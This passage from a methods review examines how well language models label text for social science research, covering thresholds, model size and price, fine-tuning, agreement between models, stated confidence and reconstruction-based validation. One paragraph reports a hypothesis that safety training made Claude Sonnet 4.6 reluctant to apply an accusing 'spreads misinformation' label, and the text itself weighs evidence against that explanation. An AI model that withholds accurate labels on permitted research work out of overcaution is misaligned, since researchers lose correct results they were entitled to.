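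*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Guo and colleagues used the decision model Jev to detect failures such as flattery, deception and leaks of private information in other models' answers. Its median AUC was 0.886 across the 31 benchmarks that allowed a yes-or-no question, but its average probability often differed from the benchmark's base rate, so the usual threshold of 0.5 didn't suit every task. They suggest setting the threshold with ten labelled items. This raised F1 on tasks where Jev flagged too few cases, but lowered it by 0.025 on the benchmarks with the best-checked labels. Ten items are also too few for a rare construct, because at a base rate of 5 percent, ten randomly chosen items have a 60 percent chance of containing no true case.

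No threshold can help a model whose scores don't separate the classes. Villuri and colleagues also asked a model to track an ant's position through a series of moves. On long paths, the gap between its yes and no scores had an AUC of 0.54, so any cut-off would have given nearly random answers.

A model can even rank texts worse than chance. The assistant version of Gemma 3 12B tended to score the human-written messages in Laubrock's chats as more AI-like than the AI-written ones, with a d′ of −1.09 (an AUC of about 0.22). The texts contained enough information to do better, since a simple classifier that counted words reached a d′ of 1.73. Most of the assistant models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs. Reversing Gemma's answers would have helped on the chats but hurt on a set of textbook summaries, where its d′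 was positive.

Changing the threshold only partly helps when the model's definition of hate differs from the intended one. If a model gives "You are human garbage" a higher hate score than a contemptuous sentence about women, any threshold low enough to catch the sentence about women will also flag the personal insult.

Gemma-3-1B's labels are not enough to determine which of these faults it has. Its scores may contain nothing useful, or they may rank the items well, as Qwen3-0.6B's did even though its labels were equally uninformative.

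### When the model returns only a label

The best remedy is to get a score, preferably from the model's token probabilities (how likely it considers each possible next piece of text). Researchers can read these from models they run themselves and get them from some commercial services. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) used AUC to measure how well several kinds of score separated a model's correct labels from its wrong ones, across eleven open models and five datasets. Scores from token probabilities had average AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for asking the model how confident it was or running it ten times and counting the most common answer.

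A researcher without access to probabilities can still ask the model for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, which gives ten possible cut-offs. The researcher needs labelled items to choose among them, because a rating of 5 from the model may not match the codebook's borderline. If the ratings cluster on a few values, fewer of the cut-offs will be useful.

Prompt wording also moves the threshold, but not by a predictable amount. Laubrock told models that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts were AI-written. The higher figure made them more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 they gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the figure. Discriminability changed much less than the threshold did. Five of the six assistant models shifted their thresholds 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as an ideal judge would have, given the same figures. Changing the order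 of the two options also moved the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models deciding whether to refuse unsafe requests. Temperature is no better a control, since Cacioli found that it changed both the threshold and discriminability.

Labelled examples in the prompt can do more. Four worked examples moved Qwen3-0.6B's threshold almost exactly to the middle of its scores and raised its accuracy to 82 percent, about as much as the fitted cut-off did. In Laubrock's study, 16 examples improved the ranking itself in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages, while two examples hardly helped.

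If the model gives only a yes or no, the researcher can treat each prompt as a different threshold, measure its sensitivity and specificity on labelled items, and keep the one whose errors do the least harm. A moderator who sends flagged posts to human reviewers can accept many false alarms to catch more hate speech, while one who removes posts automatically can't. But the available prompts may not include a suitable threshold. Across Kotte's four prompts, Mistral's estimates of the share of hateful tweets ranged from 65.0 to 75.2 percent, while the true share was 43.0 percent.

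## Why do larger models not always win?

When a model misreads a construct or puts its threshold in the wrong place, many researchers try a larger one next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Current models have from a few hundred million to hundreds of billions of them. The belief that larger models are better comes partly from scaling laws, which predict that larger models will be better at guessing the next word in a text. Applying a codebook is a different skill, but larger models do label text better on average.

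### What size buys

The gains from size are easiest to see within one family of models. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 beat the 8-billion-parameter version by 4.3 percent in average F1 on text classification. The lead shrank to 1.6 percent after correction for a bias in how the models score labels of different lengths, so more than half of it had little to do with understanding the texts. In *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025), which covers the older XGLM and BLOOMZ families, classification scores rose clearly with size when the prompt included two worked examples.

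Size also helps among the much smaller models that researchers fine-tune. In *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), a study of sorting long documents by policy topic, the large version of XLM-RoBERTa did better than every other model, and the researchers attributed this to its size.

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 900 Reddit comments about three claims that fact-checkers had rated false or mostly false. They asked seven zero-shot models whether each comment spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. Llama models with 3B, 8B and 70B parameters had macro-F1 scores of 36, 42 and 47. Lee and colleagues still conclude that scaling does not help, partly because the 8B model beat the 70B model 53 to 43 on one topic when the prompt used labels written for that topic. On the other two topics, the 70B model scored at least 12 points higher.

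### Three families at several sizes

McLaren and colleagues ran the most careful test of size, comparing several sizes from each of three model families on the four political science tasks described earlier. Gemma 3's macro-F1, averaged over the four tasks, rose steeply from 6.7 at 270M parameters to 15.7 at 1B, 40.5 at 4B and 50.2 at 12B, then levelled off, with 48.5 at 27B. Qwen 3's average rose and fell as size increased, with 18.2 at 600M, 41.7 at 1.7B, 36.8 at 4B, 48.8 at 8B, 46.9 at 14B and 54.1 at 32B.

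DeepSeek R1 had the strangest results. The averages below cover all four tasks, and the last two columns cover the task of labelling economic news as positive or negative.

| DeepSeek R1 variant | Built on | Average macro-F1 | Average kappa | Economic news, macro-F1 | Economic news, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 | 6.1 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 49% |
| 8B | Llama | 40.3 | 0.35 | 67.9 | 70% |
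| 14B | Qwen 2.5 | 18.1 | 0.36 | 6.9 | 69% |
| 32B | Qwen 2.5 | 22.9 | 0.41 | 17.9 | 72% |
| 70B | Llama | 43.0 | 0.43 | 73.5 | 74% |

McLaren and colleagues describe the family as peaking at 8B. The 70B variant has a slightly higher plain average across the four tasks than the 8B, but macro-F1 fell by more than half between 8B and 14B.

The researchers traced the drop to how DeepSeek made these models. Developers often produce small models by distillation, which means training a small "student" to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". DeepSeek used other companies' finished models as its students, with Llama for 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 for other sizes, including 14B. Moving from 8B to 14B therefore changes the underlying model as well as the size. The model names in Ollama, the program the researchers used to run the models, don't show this, and they found out only when they investigated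 the odd results.

The table also suggests what the change of base model did. Kappa rises at every step, and the 14B variant labelled economic news almost as accurately as the 8B one. Its macro-F1 collapsed anyway, probably because stray replies counted as extra classes, as they seem to have done for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on the same task. Suppose that the two real classes each have an F1 of about 0.68 and that there are 18 stray labels:

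$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.68 + 18 \times 0}{20} = 0.068$$

This is close to the 14B variant's score of 6.9. Six stray labels would explain the 32B variant's 17.9 in the same way. The Llama-based variants show no sign of the problem on this task, so the base model seems to have mattered mostly because it affected how reliably the variants kept to the permitted answers.

The other two families also look more regular when measured by kappa. Qwen 3's average kappa was 0.16, 0.29, 0.40, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.42 from smallest to largest, and Gemma 3's was 0.37 at both 12B and 27B. In all three families, larger models agreed with people at least about as well as smaller ones, apart from one small dip in Qwen 3, but most of the gain came before about 12B. These are single runs on four tasks, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

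### Price as a stand-in for size

Researchers usually can't look up the size of the strongest commercial models. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that OpenAI withheld the number of parameters from GPT-4's technical report. They also note that companies' prices need not reflect their computing costs, so price is only a rough guide to size, even though larger models cost more to run.

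Ibrahim and Zaki recorded the September 2026 price of each of their 19 language models. Across all 19, the more expensive models generally scored higher. The rank correlation between price and average macro-F1 over the 18 tasks was about 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. Among the seven models that cost more than 80 cents per 1,000 items, however, the correlation was about zero.

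| Model | Dollars per 1,000 items | Average macro-F1, 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.90 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.08 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.65 | 64.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.65 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.42 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.02 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.86 | 65.8 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about a ninth as much as Fable 5.1, which led none of the 18 tasks. Besides the highest average, Gemini had the highest median, 66.9, on the 15 tasks that Ibrahim and Zaki used for their main comparisons.

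Fable 5.1 may have been as good at the tasks as Gemini. It returned no usable label for 326 of the 7,977 items, compared with 35 for Gemini. The scoring seems to have counted missing labels as wrong on implicit hate. If it did so on every task, and Fable would have got about two-thirds of its missing items right, missing labels lowered Fable's accuracy by roughly 2.4 points more than Gemini's. Their average macro-F1 scores also differ by 2.4 points. The match is partly luck, because accuracy and macro-F1 are different measures, but missing labels could account for much of the gap. Even so, Fable's higher price brought no visible improvement.

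Published parameter counts can also be misleading. Gemma 4 31B had a higher average (57.8) than Qwen3 235B (54.1) or GPT-OSS 120B (53.2), but the two larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word they process. Qwen3 235B uses about 22 billion at a time, fewer than Gemma's 31 billion. GPT-OSS 120B was the cheapest of the 19 models, despite having nearly four times as many parameters as Gemma.

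### Small classifiers trained on the task

Some very small models also compete with the largest ones. In 2023, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with fewer than 400 million parameters, on each task. Its scores still beat those of the best zero-shot model of September 2026 on 9 of the 17 tasks with a published figure.

Five of those nine leads are smaller than four points, which makes them ties on test sets of this size. RoBERTa-large was clearly better on empathy (by 40 points), emotion, politeness and figurative language. The best zero-shot models led by more than 20 points on six tasks, including dialect and stance, where RoBERTa-large scored about as well as random guessing. But this comparison favours zero-shot models, because it uses whichever one scored highest on each task. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone scored lower than RoBERTa-large on ten tasks.

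The Reddit comments show what a small model can learn from labelled examples that a larger one can't work out from instructions. For the claim that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, Lee and colleagues' codebook counted a comment as "belief" if it expressed public outrage, hostility to billionaires or a call to action. For the claim that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach, political jokes could count as belief. These conventions are reasonable, since people who comment angrily usually accept the claim. But the zero-shot prompt said only "spreads misinformation", and a reader given that instruction could easily put an angry comment about billionaires under "neutral or unrelated commentary".

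The smaller base version of RoBERTa, trained on 240 labelled comments per topic, reached a macro-F1 of 62, against 50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best zero-shot model. On the belief class alone, RoBERTa's F1 was 52 and Haiku's was 34. The 3B Llama model's F1 on that class was 47, below the 50 that a program would score by labelling every comment "belief".

A more capable model is better at working out what a comment means, but capability alone cannot reveal how the annotators labeled a particular kind of comment. The examples provide that information, and so does a detailed codebook. When Lee and colleagues replaced the generic labels with ones such as "outrage" and "endorse", Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65, 52 and 54 on the three topics, an average of 57. That closed much of the gap with RoBERTa, although the researchers wrote those labels after reading the same comments they used for scoring.

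Results on other tasks are mostly similar. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared approaches on 32 datasets in eight languages. Zero-shot models did well on sentiment, but other approaches, including classifiers trained on human labels, beat them on the remaining tasks. Sentiment is probably the label whose everyday meaning is closest to what annotators apply. By contrast, in *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025), the larger language models beat RoBERTa on a three-class problem, while simple classifiers did very well on a two-class one.

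Fine-tuning also has limits. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares two fine-tuned models, with 170,623 labelled terrorist incidents to train on, only 613 of them hijackings. The models were nearly equal on common attack types, and both struggled on rare ones. ConfliBERT, trained from the start on texts about armed conflict, was right 79.3 percent of the time. ModernBERT, a newer and larger general model trained on vastly more text, was right 75.5 percent.

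A tiny model can also score well on a task because it saw similar labelled data in training. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Von, a decision model with 0.4 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. It scored 76.6 on emotion, almost 15 points above Opus 5, the best language model on that task. On discourse acts it scored 28.0, against 69.7 for Opus 5. Von may have been trained on labelled examples from this emotion dataset or one like it. The benchmarks are public, and Ibrahim and Zaki say they can't rule out contamination.

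### What holds larger models back

Failure to follow the output format is the best-supported explanation. It probably accounts for the collapse of the mid-sized DeepSeek variants and much of Fable 5.1's deficit, and researchers can detect it by counting replies that match no permitted label. It can't explain every case. Lee and colleagues repeated failed requests until every comment had a valid label, and Sonnet 4.6 still scored 42 with the generic labels, eight points below the smaller Haiku 4.5.

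Distillation is a well-supported explanation for DeepSeek R1, whose variants have different base models. For Qwen 3, McLaren and colleagues suggest that some sizes may copy their teacher model less closely than others, but they didn't test this, and there is little difference in kappa to explain.

Larger models may also be more likely to keep to a label's ordinary meaning when given a different one. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, sought tasks on which larger models did worse. One of the 11 winning tasks redefined a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4. A model needs the same kind of flexibility when a codebook gives a common word a special meaning.

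Researchers at Google soon tested the 11 tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power. Scores kept falling with size on only four tasks, and on six they fell and then recovered as the models grew. Later work, cited by McLaren and colleagues, found that larger models were better than smaller ones at learning unfamiliar meanings from examples in the prompt. The general claim that larger models rely more on what they learned in training has therefore not held up, though it may still be true for a given model and a label given on its own.

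Sonnet 4.6 could be such a case. With the label "spreads misinformation", its F1 on the belief class was 17, half of Haiku's 34. With the topic-specific labels, it beat Haiku on all three topics. Lee and colleagues think safety training made Sonnet less likely to apply the accusing label. But Sonnet refused only 5 of 900 comments, and an older Claude model labelled those five, so refusals can't have caused the low score. Either a reluctance to accuse or a stricter reading of "spreads misinformation" would produce this pattern. An experiment could distinguish the two by keeping the definition fixed and changing only the accusing words.

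The evidence that developers train large models for other skills is less direct. *SHARE* (Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training methods work best in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and suit the interpretive work of the social sciences less well. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare classification before and after such training. Ibrahim and Zaki measured the effect of training at a fixed size, using a 0.6B model that another developer had trained to make calibrated choices among fixed options. Its median macro-F1 was 36.1, compared with 27.8 for the same model without that training. So the aim of training matters, but the result doesn't show that training on mathematics makes a model worse at labelling.

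The explanation with the weakest support is that long reasoning overturns a correct first judgement. McLaren and colleagues offer it as a possible reason why DeepSeek R1's macro-F1 on economic news fell from 71 to 47 when they asked it to reason step by step. But a single stray label would produce the same drop by adding a third class that scores zero, since two classes at 71 and one at zero average 47. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that models became less accurate on some puzzles with distracting details as they reasoned for longer, so the effect can happen. For labelling, the better-documented problem is that models can reach their output limit while still reasoning. On Ibrahim and Zaki's first attempt, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3 returned many empty replies for this reason.

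### Starting small

Stoltz and colleagues recommend that social scientists start with small, open models and move up only if those fail on a labelled sample of the researcher's own texts. Their main reason is replication. Anyone can download an open model, keep a frozen copy and share it, whereas a company can withdraw a commercial model or change it without changing its name. A smaller model also runs on more people's computers. The memory it needs is easy to estimate:

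$$\text{memory in gigabytes} \approx \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Quantisation stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, a 12B model needs about 6 gigabytes and fits on a typical home graphics card, which has 8 to 12 gigabytes, but a 27B model needs 13.5 and doesn't fit. In McLaren and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 did as well at 12B as at 27B, so a researcher with a home computer would have lost nothing on those tasks by using the smaller model.

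Stoltz and colleagues also argue that small models save energy, though the savings depend on how much text a model writes. The 27B Gemma model used less energy than the smallest DeepSeek R1 variant (1.5B) because R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers.

Small open models also sometimes do better than commercial ones. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), a study of hate speech, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8B version of DeepSeek R1 often beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these models are now old, and the sizes of the two commercial ones are not public.

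The strongest objection is that small models are usually worse, sometimes by a lot. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that labels from small models led to wrong conclusions for about half of the hypotheses tested, compared with 31 percent for the largest models. Among the 19 language models in the September 2026 comparison, no open model scored highest on any task. Gemma 4 31B, which is small by current standards, came within four points of the best language model on only 3 of the 18 tasks and trailed it by more than ten points on 10 of them. A researcher who stopped at the first model that seemed good enough might never learn that another was much better.

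Stoltz and colleagues also want every model checked against labelled data, so the two positions differ mainly on where to begin. At 2026 prices, a researcher doesn't have to choose between them. Labelling 300 items with all 19 of Ibrahim and Zaki's language models would cost less than eight dollars, far less than paying people to produce the gold labels. The price difference between models becomes serious only when the researcher labels the full collection. At the same prices, labelling a million items would cost about $7,900 with Fable 5.1, $860 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $55 with Gemma 4 31B.

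## Can anything other than labelled data show whether a model will work?

Most of the expense of checking a model is in the gold labels. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, estimated that one crowd worker would cost about $130 to label 1,000 social media posts for five categories, while each of their six language models did it for between 5 cents and $9. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for cheaper evidence, such as a model's place on a leaderboard, its agreement with other models, its stated confidence, the features of the task, or a test in which the model checks its own labels.

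These checks can expose some failures, but they can't confirm that a model applies the researcher's codebook, because a model that consistently and confidently applied a different rule could pass them all.

### Leaderboards

Most leaderboards rank models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. Wang and colleagues chose their models partly from one such ranking, then used them to label 97,696 posts from X about the 2024 US election. The models decided separately whether each post was conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. For 1,000 of the posts, the researchers compared each model's labels with the majority view of three crowd workers.

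Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest and most expensive of the six models, had the lowest kappa on conspiracy (0.56) and hate speech (0.28). Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a home computer, scored 0.60 and 0.38 on those labels and had the highest kappa on speculation (0.37). Some of these gaps may be chance, since probably fewer than 100 of the 1,000 posts were hate speech. All six models are also now old. Still, a ranking based on coding and general knowledge would hardly have put the 8B model near the top.

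General ability helps with labelling. But a researcher who uses a leaderboard score to predict how well a model will label a single construct has to assume that skill at coding and reasoning carries over to labelling, and that skill at labelling in general carries over to that construct. The second assumption is weaker, since nearly half of the differences between models on Ziems and colleagues' tasks were specific to the task.

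Leaderboards would be better evidence if they included labelling tasks from the social sciences, but few do. *BenCSSmark* (Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. Social scientists have no tradition of improving their methods by competing on shared benchmarks, so their labelled datasets stay scattered and in different formats. Computer scientists have concentrated on a few tasks with commercial uses, such as sentiment and hate speech. And many studies need a category that nobody has measured before. For example, one researcher wanted to know how many messages to politicians were critical or supportive rather than hateful. She found no tool that made this distinction, so she built her own classifier.

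As a result, developers don't optimise their models for most social science tasks, and it's unclear how well the models do on them. Chatelain and colleagues have started to fill the gap with 27 French-language datasets. The tasks include finding reform pledges in party manifestos, political prophecies in radio commentary and unattributed quotes in newspapers. The datasets are private because many of the texts are proprietary or contain personal information. This should also help keep the labels out of models' training data, but outsiders can't yet use the benchmark to compare models.

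Even with a full set of scores, a researcher would have to test a new category separately. Familiar task names do not help much either. Chatelain and colleagues point out that social scientists would hardly consider frame detection (finding the angle from which a text presents an issue) the same task in today's social media posts as in early twentieth-century newspapers.

### Agreement between models

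Agreement among models from several companies does not prove that a label is right. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) measured how often models agree. Seven models from seven developers each scored 1,946 earnings calls from 2024 on 13 measures. In these calls, executives of large American companies answer analysts' questions. Every model received the same definitions, scales and instructions.

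The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52, but it was 0.85 for sentiment, 0.76 for innovation and 0.32 for integrity. Agreement between models, like accuracy, therefore depends on the construct.

Comparing two models' labels can reveal a minimum level of error without any human labels. When the models label the same text differently, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of texts on which they differ. If they differ on 30 percent of the texts, one of them must be wrong on at least 15 percent.

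But the researcher won't know which model is wrong. In one call, Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion but gave the call zero. Both models had found the relevant passage but differed on whether tariffs count as political risk.

A precise rule did not guarantee agreement. The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for a measure that required the models to count specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. The models counted words very badly, giving totals from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47.

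Newer models agree more with each other. In September 2026, the researchers rescored 250 of the calls with the latest models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two developers' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the counting measure and from 0.68 to 0.73 on how clearly managers answered, but barely changed on sentiment (0.91 to 0.92). On the counting measure, both models' scores also moved closer to those of a program that applies the rule directly, so the models had become more accurate as well as more alike.

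High agreement is harder to interpret, because models can share errors. Suppose that three models are each right on 80 percent of texts, and the label is yes or no. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on 68 percent of the texts, and the majority vote is right on

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 90 \text{ percent}$$

If three models are each right on 80 percent of texts and make the same mistakes, they agree on every text, but their majority vote is also right on only 80 percent. The vote would be more accurate if their mistakes were independent, even though the models would agree less often.

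Models probably share many errors, because they learn from much of the same web text and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. In the hate speech audit described earlier, four models gave the same wrong answer on far more sentences than would be expected by chance.

The election posts support the same conclusion. On speculation, the average kappa between two models was 0.58, but each model's kappa against the crowd workers' majority view was only 0.26 to 0.37. The crowd workers are a poor standard, since their average kappa with one another was 0.21, but their noise explains only part of the gap. Under the assumptions used earlier for Ferrara's experts (a right answer for every post, equally common labels and independent mistakes), a kappa of 0.21 implies that each worker is right about 73 percent of the time and a majority of three about 82 percent. A kappa of 0.58 implies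 that each model is right about 88 percent of the time. The kappa between a model and the crowd majority should then be about 0.49, well above what any of the six models reached.

So the models seem to have had something in common that the crowd workers lacked, perhaps an error or a reading of "speculation" that the workers didn't adopt. The calculation can't show which, and a researcher who accepted the models' agreement as proof would be assuming that the models shared a reading, not an error.

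Majority voting helps less when the models make the same errors. On speculation, the six models had an average kappa of 0.30 against the crowd, and majority votes of three models averaged 0.31. If the models' errors had been independent, the votes would have averaged about 0.44. Some of the shortfall comes from mistaken crowd labels, which count against every model at once. Votes of three beat the average single model by 0.02 to 0.05 on conspiracy and hate speech, and votes of five were slightly worse than votes of three.

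Boustanifar and Mansouri also averaged their seven models' scores. To measure how reliably the average ranks the calls, they used a generalizability coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}/7}$$

The coefficient's numerator is the variation between texts that is common to all the models' scores, and the residual is the variation specific to each model's scoring of particular texts, which averaging reduces. The coefficient reached Boustanifar and Mansouri's benchmark of 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, and five passed when they also required the level of the scores, not just the ranking, to be stable. But an error that all seven models share is part of the numerator, so it raises the coefficient. Boustanifar and Mansouri say that agreement is necessary for validity but not sufficient. The models agreed most on sentiment, but their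 sentiment scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with a standard measure that counts positive and negative words. The word count is crude, and the models may well be better, but their agreement can't establish that.

### Stated confidence

A model's confidence could replace labelled data if it were low on the tasks and texts where the model is wrong. To test this, researchers compare confidence with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among the items it labels with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of the labels are right.

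Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. The researcher sorts the items into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

Suppose a model labels 60 items with 90 percent confidence and gets 48 right, and labels 40 items with 60 percent confidence and gets 26 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Zero would mean perfect calibration.

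Ibrahim and Zaki calculated it with 15 bins for their 19 language models and for the decision model Jev. The language models had to write their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, because none of the services supplied usable token probabilities. (DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number on 55 percent of items, which the researchers treated as declining to estimate.)

Over the 15 tasks in the main comparison, the median ECE was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.157 for Jev. Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted that Jev would beat every language model because its developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities. The three Claude models did better than Jev, but it beat the other 16 language models, whose medians ranged from 0.167 to 0.333. The usual finding that language models overstate their confidence when they express it in words therefore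 no longer holds for all of them.

A good median is as unreliable a guide to one construct as a good average accuracy is.

| Task | Jev, ECE | Claude Opus 5, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 0.039 | 0.066 |
| Indian English dialect | 0.063 | 0.272 |
| Misinformation | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| Ideology of articles | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 0.185 | 0.055 |
| Empathy | 0.538 | 0.514 |

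On empathy, Jev gave 78 percent of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, and it was right on 38 percent of those. Its accuracy on the whole task was 37 percent, so its confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Opus 5 was right on 39 percent of all items, and its expected calibration error (ECE) implies that its average confidence was around 90 percent. None of the 19 language models had an ECE below 0.48 on this task. A researcher who relied on any of these models' confidence would have had no warning that something was wrong with the task.

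This is probably because confidence reflects how clearly a text fits the rule the model is applying. If that rule differs from the codebook, the model can report high confidence in a wrong label. The earnings-call results fit this explanation. When both models in a pair reported confidence above their own median, the average correlation between their scores was 0.48, slightly lower than the 0.52 for all calls. It fell to 0.33 when Boustanifar and Mansouri defined high confidence more strictly. However, the confidence ratings varied little, and about 30 percent were exactly 0.80.

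A low ECE doesn't make a model useful either. A program that guessed at random among three equally common labels and always reported 33 percent confidence would have an ECE near zero. The 0.6B decision model that Ibrahim and Zaki tested had a lower median ECE than Jev (0.128), but its median macro-F1 was 22 points lower, and its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

Within most tasks, Jev was right more often when its confidence was higher. On the median task, 38 percent of items had a confidence of at least 0.9, and Jev was right on 81.5 percent of them. But accuracy on items above this cut-off was 97.5 percent for figurative language, 92.2 percent for dialect, 64.4 percent for power and 61.1 percent for toxicity. A researcher who had found the cut-off safe for figurative language would have been badly misled by using it for toxicity.

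Sorting by confidence can also save money. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the other items to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy over many tasks was 67.4 percent, against 67.8 percent for Gemini alone, at 56 percent of the cost. With the cheaper Gemma 4 31B and a cut-off of 0.5, the median was slightly higher than for Gemma alone (63.8 against 62.6 percent), because Jev and Gemma made mistakes on different items. But on empathy, this procedure would have kept most of Jev's wrong labels. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking a small set of gold labels for each construct before trusting a confidence cut-off, so confidence can help researchers get more out of labelled data but can't replace it.

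### Predicting from the task itself

The features of a task may not show in advance whether a model will do well. Ibrahim and Zaki looked for features that predicted how far Jev trailed the best language model on each of the 15 tasks. The rank correlation with Jev's relative score was 0.41 for the number of answer options, −0.36 for label balance, −0.44 for text length and 0.01 for task difficulty, measured by the score of Ziems and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier. None of these correlations was statistically significant. The type of text also made little difference, with a median gap of 8.9 points for single messages or sentences, 12.8 for conversations and 12.2 for documents.

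With only fifteen tasks, a correlation has to be a little above 0.5 to count as significant, so Jev may really do relatively worse on long texts and relatively better when there are many options. But the result does rule out a strong, simple rule that a researcher could apply to a new task with confidence.

It also concerns the gap between Jev and the best language model, not whether any model will do well. The published scores allow a rough check of whether a task's difficulty predicts how well a language model will do. Over the 17 tasks for which Ziems and colleagues released a fine-tuned score, the rank correlation between that score and the best language model's score in September 2026 is only about 0.23. Empathy and emotion were equally easy for the fine-tuned classifier, but the best language model's score was about 30 points lower on empathy than on emotion.

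### Rebuilding the text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a way to test labels without any human reference. It treats a label as valid if a model can use it to write a text like the original. Hansen worries that human labels may themselves be unreliable, because annotators get tired and inconsistent. She also cites an estimate that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers use language models to do their tasks.

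1. The model labels a text, for example as "negative".
2. The model writes many new texts with that label, on a similar subject and in a similar style and length.
3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, measures how close the original is to each new text. The average closeness is the test statistic.
4. The researcher repeats the measurement with generated texts in place of the original, to see what values are normal when the label is certainly the one the text came from. If the original's value is in the lowest 5 percent of that range, the label fails.

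This would be circular on its own, because the same model may be bad at both labelling and writing. Hansen therefore adds two conditions. The first, which she calls annotation backtranslation, requires the model to recover the label at least 90 percent of the time when it classifies the texts it generated. The second, separation, requires texts written for different labels to differ clearly. Suppose a model calls every text negative and writes positive texts whatever label it is given. A positive original would resemble the new texts even though its label is wrong, but the separation condition would fail because the texts written for different labels would all be positive.

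Hansen tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five passages, including a bank's annual report and a Reddit comment. Simple sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) passed on all five. Clarity failed on three, even with a definition in the prompt. The test rejected the model's plainly wrong label that the bank's passage discussed investments, but it also rejected some sensible labels, so it is strict. Some passes were narrow. The annual report's "negative" label had a similarity of 0.623, against a cut-off of 0.620.

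The backtranslation condition may be the most useful because it is easy to run on its own. When Hansen gave the model five levels of sentiment, it gave the label "mostly negative" to only 5 to 7 percent of the texts it had itself written to fit that label. A researcher who saw this would know, before paying any annotators, that the model can't use that category consistently.

Hansen then compared the method with human labels on 200 sentences of financial news. The model's labels matched the human ones on 92 percent of the sentences where annotators had agreed fully and on 65 percent of those where they had agreed less. In the same two groups, 82 and 68 percent of the model's labels passed the reconstruction test. Where annotators had chosen "neutral", the model's label passed about half the time if it was "positive" and every time if it was "negative". Hansen thinks the model had picked up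 effects on share prices that the annotators missed, and the examples make this plausible.

However, the same results could occur if the model consistently misread the construct, because one model does both the labelling and the writing. Suppose a codebook counts a reply as empathetic only if it asks about the other person's experience, but the model treats any warm reply as empathetic. When asked for empathetic replies, it will write warm ones and label them empathetic, and these will differ clearly from the cold replies it writes for the other label. An original reply that is warm but does not ask about the other person's experience will resemble the warm replies, so the check will not catch its wrong label.

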